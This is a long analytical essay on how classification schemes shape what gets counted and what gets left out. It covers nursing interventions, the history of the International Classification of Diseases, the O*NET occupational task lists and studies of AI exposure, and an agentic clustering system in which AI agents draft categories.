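The University of Iowa College of Nursing reports that hundreds of health care agencies have adopted the scheme and that it has been translated into more than a dozen languages. The college's list of uses includes reimbursement and productivity measurement, the use that worried the scheme's critics.

There is little evidence that the classification improves care. *Effectiveness of a Standardized Nursing Process Using NANDA International, Nursing Interventions Classification* (Rodríguez-Suárez, González-de la Torre and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies of the classification together with two companion vocabularies, one for nursing diagnoses and one for outcomes. Eleven of the studies measured patients' health, but none measured whether patients were more satisfied or whether nurses' interventions became more effective. The largest followed 23,488 primary care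 patients for two years and compared care plans written in the standard terms with ordinary records. Both groups improved moderately. After adjustment for age, sex, treatment and exercise, the only statistically significant difference was about a third of a point in diastolic blood pressure, which is too small to matter to a patient.

Researchers have tested comparability less than one might expect. Bertocchi, Petrucci and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Nursing Terminologies and Electronic Health Records*, examined 53 studies of standard nursing vocabularies, including this one. Only 16 reported how often nurses agreed when they applied the terms, and only one of those measured agreement on interventions. For diagnoses, agreement ranged from 47% to nearly 98%. The Iowa team suspected that records might differ because some nurses chose from the terms already on the screen instead of searching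 for the right one. If so, some differences between hospitals may come from the layout of their menus.

Neither review examined whether hospitals now pay for nursing separately, or whether they have moved itemized work to cheaper staff, so it remains unclear whether the main hope or the main fear has come true. *Electronic Nursing Records*, a 2024 review, repeats an earlier Canadian judgement that nursing remains largely invisible in most electronic health records. Allen, in *Making visible the unseen elements of nursing*, describes the "organising work" that nurses do every day. This work has always been part of the job, but people have come to see it as a distraction from patient care. It is similar to the administrative work that the Iowa team left out of its first two editions.

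## The International Classification of Diseases: how categories become hard to change

The Nursing Interventions Classification has gone through eight editions in about thirty years. The International Classification of Diseases is a century older and changes more slowly. Governments adopted its tenth revision in 1990 and its eleventh in 2019. Any change to it is expensive because so many records, payments and routines now depend on it.

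### One list, many users

In 1853 an international congress of statisticians asked William Farr, who compiled England's death statistics, and Marc d'Espine to draft a list of causes of death that every country could use. They could not agree and brought separate lists to the next meeting, according to *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011). D'Espine grouped diseases by their nature, such as gouty or herpetic, while Farr relied heavily on the part of the body affected. The congress adopted a compromise that few countries used.

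Jacques Bertillon, chief of statistics for the city of Paris, had more success in 1893. He offered three lists, of 44, 99 and 161 titles. Each shorter list summarized the longer ones, so a town with few clerks could still compare itself with a large city. His main headings mostly followed Farr's parts of the body. Bertillon reasoned that theories about the nature of diseases go out of date, while individual diseases stay recognizable. He seems to have been right, since hospitals no longer group patients as "gouty".

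The list's users soon wanted different things from it. *The History of Information Infrastructures* (Bowker, 1996) mentions insurers who set payments, epidemiologists who trace new diseases and officials who decide where to open a clinic. Governments had the most influence. Under a rule made explicit in 1932, if someone died of two equally important causes, such as cholera and leukaemia, clerks were to count the one that was more useful to the state, which meant cholera. The 1938 list had a separate entry for suicide on railways because railway authorities wanted to know how many there were. Doctors in South Africa complained that the list had too few tropical diseases.

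The length of census sheets may also have limited the list. Bowker writes that it long stayed at 200 headings because a standard census sheet had 200 lines. That number is only roughly consistent with Bertillon's longest list, which had 161 titles. The sheet may have kept the list from growing much longer, but it does not explain the original length.

The evidence that the US census affected the 1909 revision is stronger. The conference was due in 1910, but the French government moved it to 1909 at the request of American census officials, who wanted the new categories in time to calculate death rates from the 1910 census. According to the Bureau of the Census' *International Classification of Causes of Sickness and Death* (1910), a committee of American doctors had planned to agree on the names of diseases before deciding how to group them, but the earlier date forced them to decide on the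 groups first.

### How a list hardens

Forms and machines first made the disease list hard to change. In 1948, the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a standard death certificate, with a line for the condition that led directly to death and space for the causes behind it. The list's sixth revision, in the same year, introduced a numbering system suited to processing large volumes of records. Equipment then affected what statisticians could find out. American offices repeatedly tried to code more than one cause per death, but succeeded only after 1968, when a computer took over selecting the main one. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026), software now queries the online version of the eleventh revision four million times a day.

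Payments came to depend on the codes as well. American hospitals first used the list to index patient records, and they wanted more detail than statisticians did. The US Public Health Service published an expanded version in 1967, and a hospital commission expanded it further the following year. Hospitals and insurers also adopted the codes for billing. *About ICD-10*, a Beyond THC blog post that quotes the *New Yorker*, reports epidemiologists' complaint that public health no longer drives how the list is managed. Once a hospital's income depends on a code, splitting or merging it changes what somebody earns, so people with no interest in statistics have a reason to oppose the change.

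Staff also learned to describe cases in terms that fit the list. In 1857 the statisticians had resolved that doctors should report causes of death using only the listed names, which Moriyama and colleagues call "a forlorn hope". Bertillon instead gave clerks a dictionary that matched the doctors' words to his titles. Payment has since influenced wording more than resolutions did. Bowker and Star describe psychoanalysts who detest the biomedical language of the American psychiatric manual but write up their patients in it because insurers pay for nothing else. That manual is a separate scheme, but anyone who bills with disease codes has the same incentive. After some years, the records give little sign of what the categories miss, as with the nursing classification.

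Finally, revising the categories makes statistics harder to compare with those of past years, which discourages change. Bertillon said in 1909 that European countries wished to be "above all comparable with themselves". At about that time, England's Registrar-General wanted to move closer to the international list but worried about needing extra staff and about "destroying the valuable continuity of our records". The 1938 conference tried to keep even the item numbers unchanged. According to the preface to its list, the delegates gave up many possible improvements to keep statistics comparable and let clerks keep their habits. Decades later, the Nordic countries put off the ninth revision for several years because they thought the drawbacks of switching would outweigh the benefits.

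An office can go through much of this process in a month. Ticket categories that an AI agent drafts on Monday may be in the request form by Wednesday and in a manager's monthly targets soon after, unless somebody has set a trial period or an expiry date.

### Tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is hard to fit into any fixed list because it can infect many organs, lie dormant for years and then return. Bertillon's headings followed the parts of the body, so applying them consistently would have divided tuberculosis among the lungs, the bones and the brain. Bertillon instead kept it together, with subdivisions by site. This gave health officials a single total for a disease that, around 1881, accounted for one in seven reported deaths. But it also meant that "diseases of the respiratory system" left out one of the worst diseases of the lungs.

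The International Classification of Diseases had no good way to record how tuberculosis changed over a patient's life. *Of Lungs and Lungers* (Star and Bowker, 1996) contrasts it with the American National Tuberculosis Association's handbooks for doctors. The 1961 handbook recommended recording how far the disease had spread, whether it was active, the results of bacterial tests, and the patient's treatment and amount of exercise. These categories changed too. The association had acknowledged in its 1950 edition that "all classifications are ephemeral", and in 1961 it brought back the label "quiescent", which it had dropped ten years earlier, because more and more patients had disease that was neither truly active nor truly inactive.

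A woman might fall ill with tuberculosis at 20, recover in a sanatorium, relapse at 45 and die at 60 of heart failure, which her scarred lungs made worse. A doctor using the handbook would have reclassified her several times. The death statistics count her once, under the cause determined by the death certificate and the coding rules. If that cause is heart disease, the main table does not show her forty-year history of tuberculosis.

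Tuberculosis also changed. After the discovery of streptomycin in the 1940s, doctors expected the disease to die out. Bourke (2022) reports that by 1961 the WHO found drug resistance in a fifth of Kenyan cases, largely because patients had not finished their treatment. The 1893 classification could not have included a category for resistance to drugs that did not yet exist. A single total for tuberculosis also cannot show whether the drugs are failing or too few people are getting them, and these problems need different remedies. Since the 1980s many patients have had both tuberculosis and HIV, and each infection can worsen the other. If the main table allows only one cause per death, either the tuberculosis programme or the HIV programme will get a total that is too low.

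Star and Bowker conclude that the list "cannot contain a protean disease". This is true of the death tables, but it is a weak criticism of them, because counting deaths does not require each patient's life story. The limitation matters more when hospitals use the same list to describe living patients. The eleventh revision partly addresses the problem by letting staff attach extra codes to a diagnosis for features such as severity or the part of the body. The WHO also says it has made the categories for drug resistance and HIV more precise. Recording features separately would also have solved the problem of Winograd's hospital diets, although staff still need time to enter the extra codes.

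### What goes into "other"

A table of bronchitis cases in Berlin from around 1900 lists 1,571 as acute, 225 as chronic and 12,844 with no further description. Almost nine in ten cases had no useful classification. Berlin's doctors were reluctant to give details, but doctors elsewhere also had good reasons to be vague. Some diseases were poorly understood, and a firm diagnosis might have required an autopsy. Vague entries also left busy doctors more time for their living patients.

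Shame was another reason, and it could lead doctors to record a death under a respectable category instead of "other". In 1927 the Netherlands began letting doctors report the true cause of death to the statistical office on an anonymous certificate, while the family received a more tactful version. Bowker reports that recorded deaths from syphilis, cancer, diabetes and suicide in Amsterdam then rose considerably, while deaths from benign tumours and from secondary conditions such as peritonitis fell. The shift probably reflected more accurate reporting rather than a change in what people died of.

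American delegates proposed dropping the ill-defined entry "children's convulsions", but the committee that revised the list kept it because otherwise too many deaths would have moved to "unknown causes" and discredited the statistics. Bertillon estimated that more than half of the deaths in Paris in 1900 would count as "other" if someone added up all the residual categories. Readers did not see this, because each part of the list had its own small "other diseases of" entry.

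Scattering residual categories throughout a scheme has some merit. "Other diseases of the stomach" is more informative to a doctor than "other", and a residual category is more honest than a precise guess. But a reader who wants to know how much of the scheme is guesswork has to add up the residual categories, since the scheme's makers have little reason to publish the total.

A residual category can also hide who is affected by the problems placed in it. In 1929 the revision conference removed the separate titles for infectious diseases that caused deaths in only a few countries, and asked for the numbers in footnotes. This saved space in most national tables, but in the few countries concerned, a serious cause of death could appear only in a footnote.

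Sometimes a residual category grows until people have to subdivide it. Star and Bowker found a bacteriology manual that sorted the "unclassified" relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium into four types.

### Revising the list

The American Public Health Association proposed in 1898 that experts should revise the list every ten years. It also proposed allotting one vote for every 1,000 registered deaths and requiring a two-thirds majority for any change. This would have given the most influence to large countries that already kept good records, and none to places where nobody registered deaths. In practice the delegates rarely voted, because Bertillon had usually collected comments and settled most disputes before they met. In 1920 he sent his proposals to more than 500 people.

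The WHO has run the revision process since 1948. Governments, scientific societies and individual experts can now submit proposals on a public website, and the WHO has processed more than 18,000 of them from 99 countries. WHO collaborating centres, mostly expert bodies inside national health systems, help edit the categories and test them in the field. Member governments then adopt each new revision at the World Health Assembly. The website may also make the reasons for a category easier to find. Bowker wrote in 1996 that officials destroyed the negotiation records whenever a new edition came out, so later readers could not see the arguments behind the categories.

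Countries can take years to switch to a new revision after its adoption. The tenth revision formally took effect in 1993, but American statisticians kept coding deaths under the ninth until the end of 1998.

A revision also needs a crosswalk, so that old figures remain usable. For deaths, statisticians usually make one by coding the same certificates under both the old and new revisions. The 1938 conference asked countries to do this for all deaths in 1940, using the fourth and fifth revisions. Dividing the new count for each cause by the old count gives a ratio that statisticians can apply to figures from earlier years.

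These ratios can be far from 1. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *International Classification of Diseases* reports that the move to the tenth revision cut deaths attributed to pneumonia and influenza by about 30%, and raised those attributed to Alzheimer's disease by 55% or more. Suppose a state counted 1,000 deaths from pneumonia and influenza in the last year of the old codes and 720 in the first year of the new ones. The new codes would have given only about 700 for the earlier year, so deaths rose by about 3%. Without the double coding, a health department might have mistaken the change of codes for a 28% fall in deaths.

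The method corrects totals but does not reclassify individual people. It also fails where the old records lack the necessary information. Bowker gives the example of a historian looking for early cases of AIDS. Patients who died of AIDS before doctors recognized it were counted under the various infections that finally killed them, and because the old statistics left out contributing causes, no crosswalk can regroup them.

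### The case for leaving it alone

Anyone who wants to know whether clean water or a vaccine saved lives has to compare deaths over decades. If experts improved the categories every year, each year's figures would be more accurate but the trend would be much harder to read. Stable categories also make cheating harder, because a government that could change them at will could hide an embarrassing number. Edgar Sydenstricker, who took part in the revision work of the 1920s, advised patience for the simpler reason that statistics "is a very unexciting field in which to work up a revolution."

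These are good reasons to change the list slowly, but they favour people whose diseases are already on it. Slow change helps a country keep ninety years of figures for a disease comparable, but it mostly hurts a country whose main diseases were never listed, because that country has no such series to protect. Several African and Southeast Asian countries had to write their own versions of the list because the international one left so little room for tropical diseases.

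### Traditional medicine in the eleventh revision

Bowker and Star complained in 1996 that the "holders of Western medicine and of colonialism" had decided what a disease was and had left out systems such as acupuncture and Ayurveda, the traditional medicine of India. The eleventh revision includes an optional chapter of conditions from traditional medicine. Supporters can argue, much as the Iowa nurses did, that many people see traditional practitioners, and that if health records have no codes for those visits, nobody can count them or find out whether the treatments help or harm.

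Critics worry that a code makes a diagnosis look established before anyone has shown that the condition exists. It may also help practitioners claim payment for treatments that do not work. The argument for counting the visits seems sound as long as nobody treats the code as evidence for the diagnosis. The ICD's history gives some reason to doubt that people will keep that distinction, since codes meant for statistics ended up on hospital bills. Making the chapter optional lets each government decide, but international figures on these conditions will then cover only the countries that use it.

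Countries have been slow to adopt the revision as a whole. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, they were to report health statistics under it from 1 January 2022. In May 2024, Dublin Core, which works on standards for describing data, counted 132 countries at some stage of the change, but only 14 had begun to collect or report data with the new codes. In May 2026, WHO still counted 132 countries "at various stages". Its online service had processed 70,000 death certificates in the previous three months, less than half of one percent of the roughly 15 million deaths that occur worldwide in that time. Countries can also code deaths with offline software, so the true share is higher, but most coded deaths probably still go into the categories of 1990 or earlier.

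## O*NET and TaskNet: the tasks an official list of occupations leaves out

The US Department of Labor publishes O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that describes 923 occupations through 18,796 statements of the tasks people do in them. The Department updates it far more often than the World Health Organization revises its list of diseases, and released a new version in August 2026, but the database is still incomplete. In October 2026, TaskNet, a Stanford study, reported that interviews with workers in six occupations had turned up 79 tasks missing from O*NET.

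### From job counselling to testing AI

In 1939 the US Employment Service published a Dictionary of Occupational Titles so that its offices could match job seekers with vacancies. O*NET, which people still use to explore careers, replaced the dictionary in the late 1990s. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) counts 12,374 occupation codes in the dictionary's 1977 edition but only 974 in a 2018 version of O*NET. Fewer occupations are cheaper to survey, but people in unusual trades now share a description with others whose work may be quite different.

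Researchers have since also used the task statements to measure what AI can do. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, judged which of 19,265 tasks a language model could speed up. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the statements and collected over 60,000 evaluations of the results from experienced workers. According to Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, existing AI benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Anthropic has sorted conversations with its Claude models by the same statements, and a group at MIT has reorganized the statements.

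This use requires a more complete list. A guide can leave out a quarter of a paralegal's job and still help someone decide whether to become one. But if researchers use the same list to calculate how much of the job AI can do, their calculation ignores that quarter of the work.

### How a task gets onto the list

Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) report in _Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus_ that people write O*NET's task statements by hand, based on interviews with workers. Surveys then ask people in each occupation whether a task is relevant to their job, how often they do it and how important it is. For some occupations, experts answer instead. Respondents can write in tasks that the list omits, but recalling a missing task is much harder than ticking a listed one, so the surveys are probably better at finding tasks to remove than tasks to add. Meisenbacher and colleagues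 also complain that updates are infrequent and the samples small.

O*NET labels each task "core" or "supplemental". Its *Task Statements* defines a core task as one that at least 67% of respondents call relevant and that has an average importance rating of at least 3 out of 5. If 40% of paralegals, mostly in small firms, sent out bills and considered this their most important task, billing would still be supplemental. The rule makes sense for describing a typical paralegal, but it favours typical workplaces over small ones.

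Researchers often shorten the list further. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) leaves out 846 tasks that have no valid importance rating, and ends up with 748 occupations. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), who asked workers which tasks they wanted AI agents to automate, filtered the list down to 2,131 tasks. There were practical reasons for both cuts, but the first study excludes any task with too few survey responses, no matter how many people do it.

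### What 132 workers described

Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026), in *TaskNet*, looked for tasks missing from O*NET by asking workers to describe their everyday duties. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, describes the procedure. The team held 132 interviews, about 22 per occupation. Its interview software collected 2,726 task reports, put them into a standard form and merged them into 202 statements. Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted the statements, though this did not add them to the public database. Another 318 people in the same occupations then rated the statements for relevance and importance.

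Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in the database and 58 refined an existing entry. EconoTimes' _Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database_ (2026) also reports that the interviews matched 75% of the 118 tasks the database lists for these occupations, which means they missed about 30.

The merging deserves more attention than the interviews, because each final statement combines 13 or 14 reports on average. If one lawyer mentions calming an angry client and another mentions explaining a bill, the software could merge both into "communicate with clients", which the database may already have, or keep them separate, in which case one or both would count as missing. The figure of 79 therefore depends on how finely the software divides tasks, and finer statements would probably have produced a higher number from the same interviews. The analysts' approval suggests that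 the statements resemble the official ones, but the analysts might also have accepted other ways of merging the reports.

Some of the missing work is new. According to EconoTimes, which cites a post by Mercor, the spread of AI has created or reshaped five tasks. Software engineers now design prompts and evaluate AI systems, and people in legal work review AI-generated material. Official lists tend to lag behind such changes. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

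But if AI accounts for only five tasks, at least 74 of the 79 need another explanation. Some may come from other changes in how people work. Many are probably duties these workers have had for years that no one listed, as happened with nurses.

The longer lists changed estimates of how exposed the occupations are to AI, raising some and lowering others. For example, if AI could speed up five of an occupation's ten listed tasks, half of its tasks are exposed. Interviews might then add five tasks to the list, although neither the job nor the AI has changed. Exposure falls to 33% if the new tasks are all client meetings that AI cannot shorten, and rises to 67% if they are all routine letters that AI could speed up.

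### How far to trust the longer list

Six occupations make up less than 1% of the database, and AI is quickly changing at least two of the fields they come from, software and law. The gap may be smaller for roofers or larger for people who care for the elderly. Twenty-two interviews per occupation also cannot cover every kind of employer.

Workers may over-report their tasks, because they are expected to give a full account of their job in an interview and few people want to sound idle. The 318 raters could mark a task as irrelevant, which offers some protection. But raters can easily agree that a plausible task belongs to their job, and the official surveys have the same weakness.

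Wang and colleagues set aside some workers' reports while building TaskNet, then checked how many of them each list covered. TaskNet covered 89% and O*NET covered 79%. But TaskNet has 202 statements for these occupations and O*NET has 118, and a list that is 71% longer should cover more. The reports also came from the same kind of interview as TaskNet. Activities in employers' job postings are a more independent test, and TaskNet covered 72.5% of those while O*NET covered 70.2%.

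The smaller lead may mean that much of the ten-point gain came from the method. It may also mean that employers leave out of their advertisements exactly the kind of work that interviews reveal. Few firms advertise for a developer who can talk an anxious colleague through a failed update, even though someone has to do that work. It is hard to tell these explanations apart without watching people work. Choosing between the tests is also partly a value choice, because it means deciding whether to treat the worker's or the employer's account of the job as the standard.

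The 30 or so official tasks that matched nothing in the interviews may be out of date, or they may be rare. Someone who tests the emergency generator once a year could easily forget to mention it, and it would be a mistake to delete the task for that reason.

A longer list is not neutral either. People who are used to explaining their work, such as lawyers, will probably give an interviewer more separate tasks than others will, which will make their jobs look more complex. Being listed also carries a risk, as it did for nurses, because an employer can use a detailed task list to choose which part of a job to automate.

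### Who counts as exposed

An exposure index scores occupations by how much of their work AI could speed up. Eloundou and colleagues built the most influential one in 2023. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi built another, using seven newer language models as raters, to test how much the results depend on the choices made in building the index.

Both indices are based on whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could save that much time by itself, and 0 if AI could not do so at all. Eloundou and colleagues gave half a point to tasks where the AI would need additional software, deeper integration with a company's systems or an ability to interpret images. Mouchel and colleagues then averaged the task scores for each occupation, weighting each task by its estimated share of working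 time.

Giving half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with further software can change which occupation ranks as more exposed. Suppose AI alone could speed up tasks that fill 30% of the time in one occupation, and further software would add another 50%. In a second occupation, the figures are 40% and 10%. With no credit for the further software, the second occupation is more exposed, at 0.40 against 0.30, but half credit puts the first ahead, at 0.55 against 0.45.

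Mouchel and colleagues recalculated their results for five levels of credit. The table gives the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need more than a general AI system | 2023 index | New index | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| A quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
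| Three quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 index, the number of exposed workers grows more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom one. The new index counts more exposed workers than the old one at low levels of credit and fewer at high levels, because its raters put far fewer tasks in the middle group (12% to 24%, compared with 41% for the old index). With half credit, the fitted index and the 2023 index rank occupations in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical orders). With no credit, the correlation drops to 0.54.

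Mouchel and colleagues call the level of credit "a choice that no data can settle". That seems slightly too strong, because data on how quickly firms build such software would help once somebody has said what the index is for. A fund that supports workers who are losing hours this year has little reason to count software that does not exist yet, but a school-leaver choosing a forty-year career should probably count nearly all of it.

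The new raters saw news and research about AI, along with descriptions of working conditions, and were told to judge each task by the part that takes up most of the time. When Mouchel and colleagues removed this material from the fitted index, the number of exposed workers rose from 30.1 million to 49.9 million.

Fitting the index to Claude use was meant to tie it to what people do with AI. But only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use, so the procedure favoured raters that gave low scores, and the model with the lowest scores of the seven received about half of the total weight. The procedure also favoured the kinds of work that Claude's users do. Moving from the 2023 index to the fitted one cuts the share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in occupations that score above 0.5 from 4.7% to 0.5%, and raises the share of the highest-paid fifth from 34.2% to 38.4%. A retraining programme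 that switched to the fitted index would have almost no reason to look at badly paid jobs.

Some individual occupations moved a long way between the 2023 index and the fitted one:

| Occupation | 2023 index | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

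These changes have no single cause, because the raters, the instructions and the weights all differ between the two. The changes also don't show that the newer scores are right, since the seven models are small and were rating what larger systems can do, and Mouchel and colleagues had no independent human check on the labels. The results are much better evidence that the scores are sensitive to choices than that any particular score is correct.

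None of these adjustments can add a task missing from the list. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimated the time shares from the official survey's questions on frequency. Each occupation's shares for listed tasks add up to one, so the hours people spend on unlisted work are spread across those tasks. The estimate also assumes that every task in an occupation takes equally long each time, so a two-minute log entry made ten times a day counts ten times as much as a daily two-hour meeting.

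The 2023 scores are becoming entrenched. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions published in November, still uses them. Anthropic's measure of Claude use also relies on them, counting a task only if the 2023 index gave it at least half a point. The measure therefore shows no use for a task that scored zero in 2023, even if thousands of people now do it with Claude.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories

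The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that projects how many people each occupation will employ, now has its own AI exposure categories. Its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), part of its employment projections, is dated 27 August 2026, as is the current edition of its *Occupational Outlook Handbook* (2026), a career guide with projections for 2025 to 2035.

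Exposure scores in research papers mostly reach economists and officials. The Bureau's readers include students and career counsellors, who are unlikely to look up how anyone calculated a category. A student deciding between court reporting and paralegal work would get opposite advice from the 2023 index and the fitted one. The Bureau also has to choose the cutoffs between categories, whatever scores it relies on, and two occupations with almost the same score can fall into different categories.

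Exposure indices measure whether AI could save time, which can make a worker more valuable or less needed, but readers may also take "exposed" to mean "doomed". In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a national survey and found that exposure scores explain only part of the variation in how much workers use generative AI. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it.

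The Bureau revises the handbook every year, so it can correct a category each time. But if an occupation moves to another category because the method changed, most readers will assume that the job itself changed. The Bureau could prevent this by scoring occupations under both the old and the new method in the year the method changes, as health statisticians do with death certificates.

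## Agentic clustering: a team of AI agents that proposes categories

Clustering means sorting items into groups without starting from a list of categories. Statisticians have long done this with formulas, and the Iowa team used one to arrange its nursing interventions. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes a system in which a team of AI agents does the clustering. The user supplies texts, such as customers' questions, and the system returns named and described categories and sorts each text into one of them or into "none". Löwe and Silcock released it as an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so an office can try it without hiring a statistician.

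In agentic clustering, AI agents rather than people write the categories, but both people and agents make value choices at almost every step. It is usually possible to tell which of them made each choice.

### From texts to draft categories

The user gives the system the texts and a permitted range for the number of categories, such as 10 to 15, and may add a lens, such as "cluster by issue type". Every agent receives the lens word for word and relies mainly on it in doubtful cases. The lens and the range are the user's value choices, and probably the most important ones in the whole process. If the user leaves out the lens, the model groups the texts by whatever similarities it defaults to, and researchers have begun to measure these defaults.

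An agent called the orchestrator runs the process without reading the texts. It looks at the results so far, decides which agent to start next and chooses whether to accept that agent's advice. Earlier systems followed a fixed sequence of steps, which Löwe and Silcock blame for categories that were far too broad or far too narrow. But with a flexible sequence, a reviewer can no longer tell from the program's code which choices went into a particular scheme, and needs the record of that run.

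The orchestrator usually begins with six or seven proposers. Each reads a random sample of texts (several hundred if they are short, a few dozen if they are long) and drafts its own list of categories. The orchestrator also writes a style directive for each proposer. One might be told to separate texts that differ only slightly, another to merge categories when in doubt, and another to group by action instead of by object. Grouping by action puts "reset my password" with "reset the thermostat", while grouping by object puts it with "my password has expired". The directives cannot override the user's lens, but they determine which alternatives get considered.

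Random samples favour common kinds of text. If 15 texts out of 4,156 concern the same rare problem, a sample of 300 will contain about one of them, and a proposer can hardly base a category on a single text.

The synthesizer then merges the drafts into one scheme. It joins categories from different proposers if their names and descriptions are similar and a handful of the texts behind them look alike. It keeps a category that only one proposer found, but marks it as less certain. It also has to keep the number of categories within the permitted range, so it merges more readily when the user allows only a few. Suppose the drafts include "forgotten password", "locked after too many attempts" and "account closed by mistake", but the user's limit leaves room for only one of them. The synthesizer decides which distinction to give up, and if it merges all three into "account access", the totals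 won't show how often the company closes accounts by mistake.

### Testing the draft

The auditor tests the scheme on texts that no agent has read. It assigns each text to a category with a confidence score from 1 (a forced guess) to 5 (an obvious fit), or to "none". A category with mean confidence below 3 counts as weak.

Löwe and Silcock also chose to require at least five texts from these audits in each category before the scheme can be final. If a category has fewer, the auditor searches for likely candidates. This guards against categories based on a fluke, but it makes it harder for rare problems to qualify, because texts that the proposers have already read do not count. A problem with eight examples in the archive could fail the test because the proposers happened to read four of them.

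When the auditor finds a weak category, the orchestrator can send an investigator to search the texts and recommend merging, splitting, renaming, adding or removing categories, or leaving them unchanged. If the investigator decides against a change, it records the rejected idea so that other agents do not propose it again. This saves work, but a category rejected early may not be reconsidered.

In a collection of questions to an online bank, the investigator found two problems with the draft categories. One customer wrote, "I didn't receive the right amount of cash back", and the synthesizer created a category for loyalty rewards. The auditor had trouble placing texts in it. The investigator found at least 15 complaints about cash machines that had paid out the wrong amount, and none about rewards, so it had the category rewritten. It also found 40 questions from people who had a working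 PIN and wanted to change it. The draft had categories only for forgotten PINs, blocked PINs and new cards, so these customers would have been counted under problems they did not have.

### The critic's six checks

Once the auditor has finished, a critic gives the scheme a pass, a warning or a fail on each of six points:

- Overlap: whether any two categories are redundant.
- Gaps: whether any kind of text lacks a category.
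- Granularity: whether some categories are much broader or narrower than others.
- Boundaries: whether the agents can tell similar categories apart, even in borderline cases.
- Descriptions: whether each description defines a general idea or merely fits the examples the agents have seen.
- Number: whether the count is within the permitted range.

None of these concerns who would be better or worse off under the scheme. The critic does treat categories that are coherent but unsuited to the user's stated purpose as a serious fault, which protects whoever wrote the lens but does little for anyone else. The warehouse supervisor whose four requests ended up under three headings would want to call that a gap, but the critic looks for gaps among texts that fit no category, and each of her requests fits one.

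Löwe and Silcock warn that a model's biases about what is a natural category, what is noise and how to treat minority dialects will carry over into the scheme, especially when the texts are about people. They also warn that a user can name any lens, including political affiliation. The critic's checklist covers neither warning. A seventh check would be easy to add but hard for an agent to carry out, because it can't tell from the help requests what a manager will do with the totals.

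The orchestrator can declare the scheme final when the critic raises no blocking issues, coverage exceeds 85% and every category has a mean confidence of at least 4. It can also stop when the last two or three actions have brought no improvement, so a final scheme may fall short of these thresholds. Even a scheme that meets them can leave almost 15% of texts without a category. Those texts may come mostly from one group of people, which is a reason to measure coverage for each group. The confidence threshold favors categories that a model can easily recognize, whether or not the organization needs them most.

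### Sorting every text, and what ends up as "none"

A cheaper model does the final sorting. It reads one text at a time, along with the categories' names and descriptions, and picks a category or "none". It sees no example texts, so the wording of a description determines which texts are counted. In a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, one category was for people asking why their bank account was blocked. The model put "how can i unfreeze my bank account" under "none", because the description covered only people who asked why. The fault was in the scheme, since the model applied it correctly.

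The same collection has 1,000 requests that its makers marked as outside the assistant's scope. In one run, the system put 109 of them into named categories. In another, it put 711 there, because the agents treated the leftover requests as a gap in the categories and created new ones, such as trivia and household tips. Whether to treat a request for a household tip as an unmet need or as noise is a value choice, and here it depended on chance variation between runs.

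### The adjusted Rand index

Löwe and Silcock tested the system on texts that people had already sorted, and measured how closely the two groupings matched. Their main measure is the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index takes every possible pair of texts and gives the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, either because both put the two texts together or because both keep them apart. Since two random groupings would also agree on some pairs, the adjusted version corrects for chance:

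adjusted index = (Rand index − value expected by chance) / (maximum value − value expected by chance)

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

Suppose a sales rep and a warehouse worker each report a login problem and a printer problem. An older scheme, made by people, puts the two login requests together and the two printer requests together. A new system groups the four requests by team instead. The groupings differ on four of the six pairs of requests and match on the two pairs that both keep apart, so the Rand index is 2/6, or 1/3. Random groupings of the same sizes would score 5/9 on average. The adjusted index is therefore (1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9), which is −0.5.

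Sorting by team is a workable way to group these requests, yet it scores worse than a random grouping would on average. If the system had followed the older scheme but needlessly separated the two printer requests, it would have scored 0.57. The manual page *sklearn.metrics.adjusted_rand_score*, from the programming library scikit-learn, has examples with the same two results. The index gives a much higher score to a flawed copy of the older scheme than to a good scheme that groups requests on a different basis.

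### Results on seven benchmarks

The table compares the system with the best earlier method on each benchmark when both were given the number of categories in the human scheme. It also lists how many categories the system produced when Löwe and Silcock did not specify a number.

| Benchmark | Texts | Human categories | Categories chosen by the system | Adjusted Rand index | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
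| Banking77 (questions to a bank) | 3,080 | 77 | 72 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 5,500 | 150 | 177 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| MASSIVE, by intent (requests to a voice assistant) | 2,974 | 60 | 57 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| MASSIVE, by domain (the same requests) | 2,974 | 18 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
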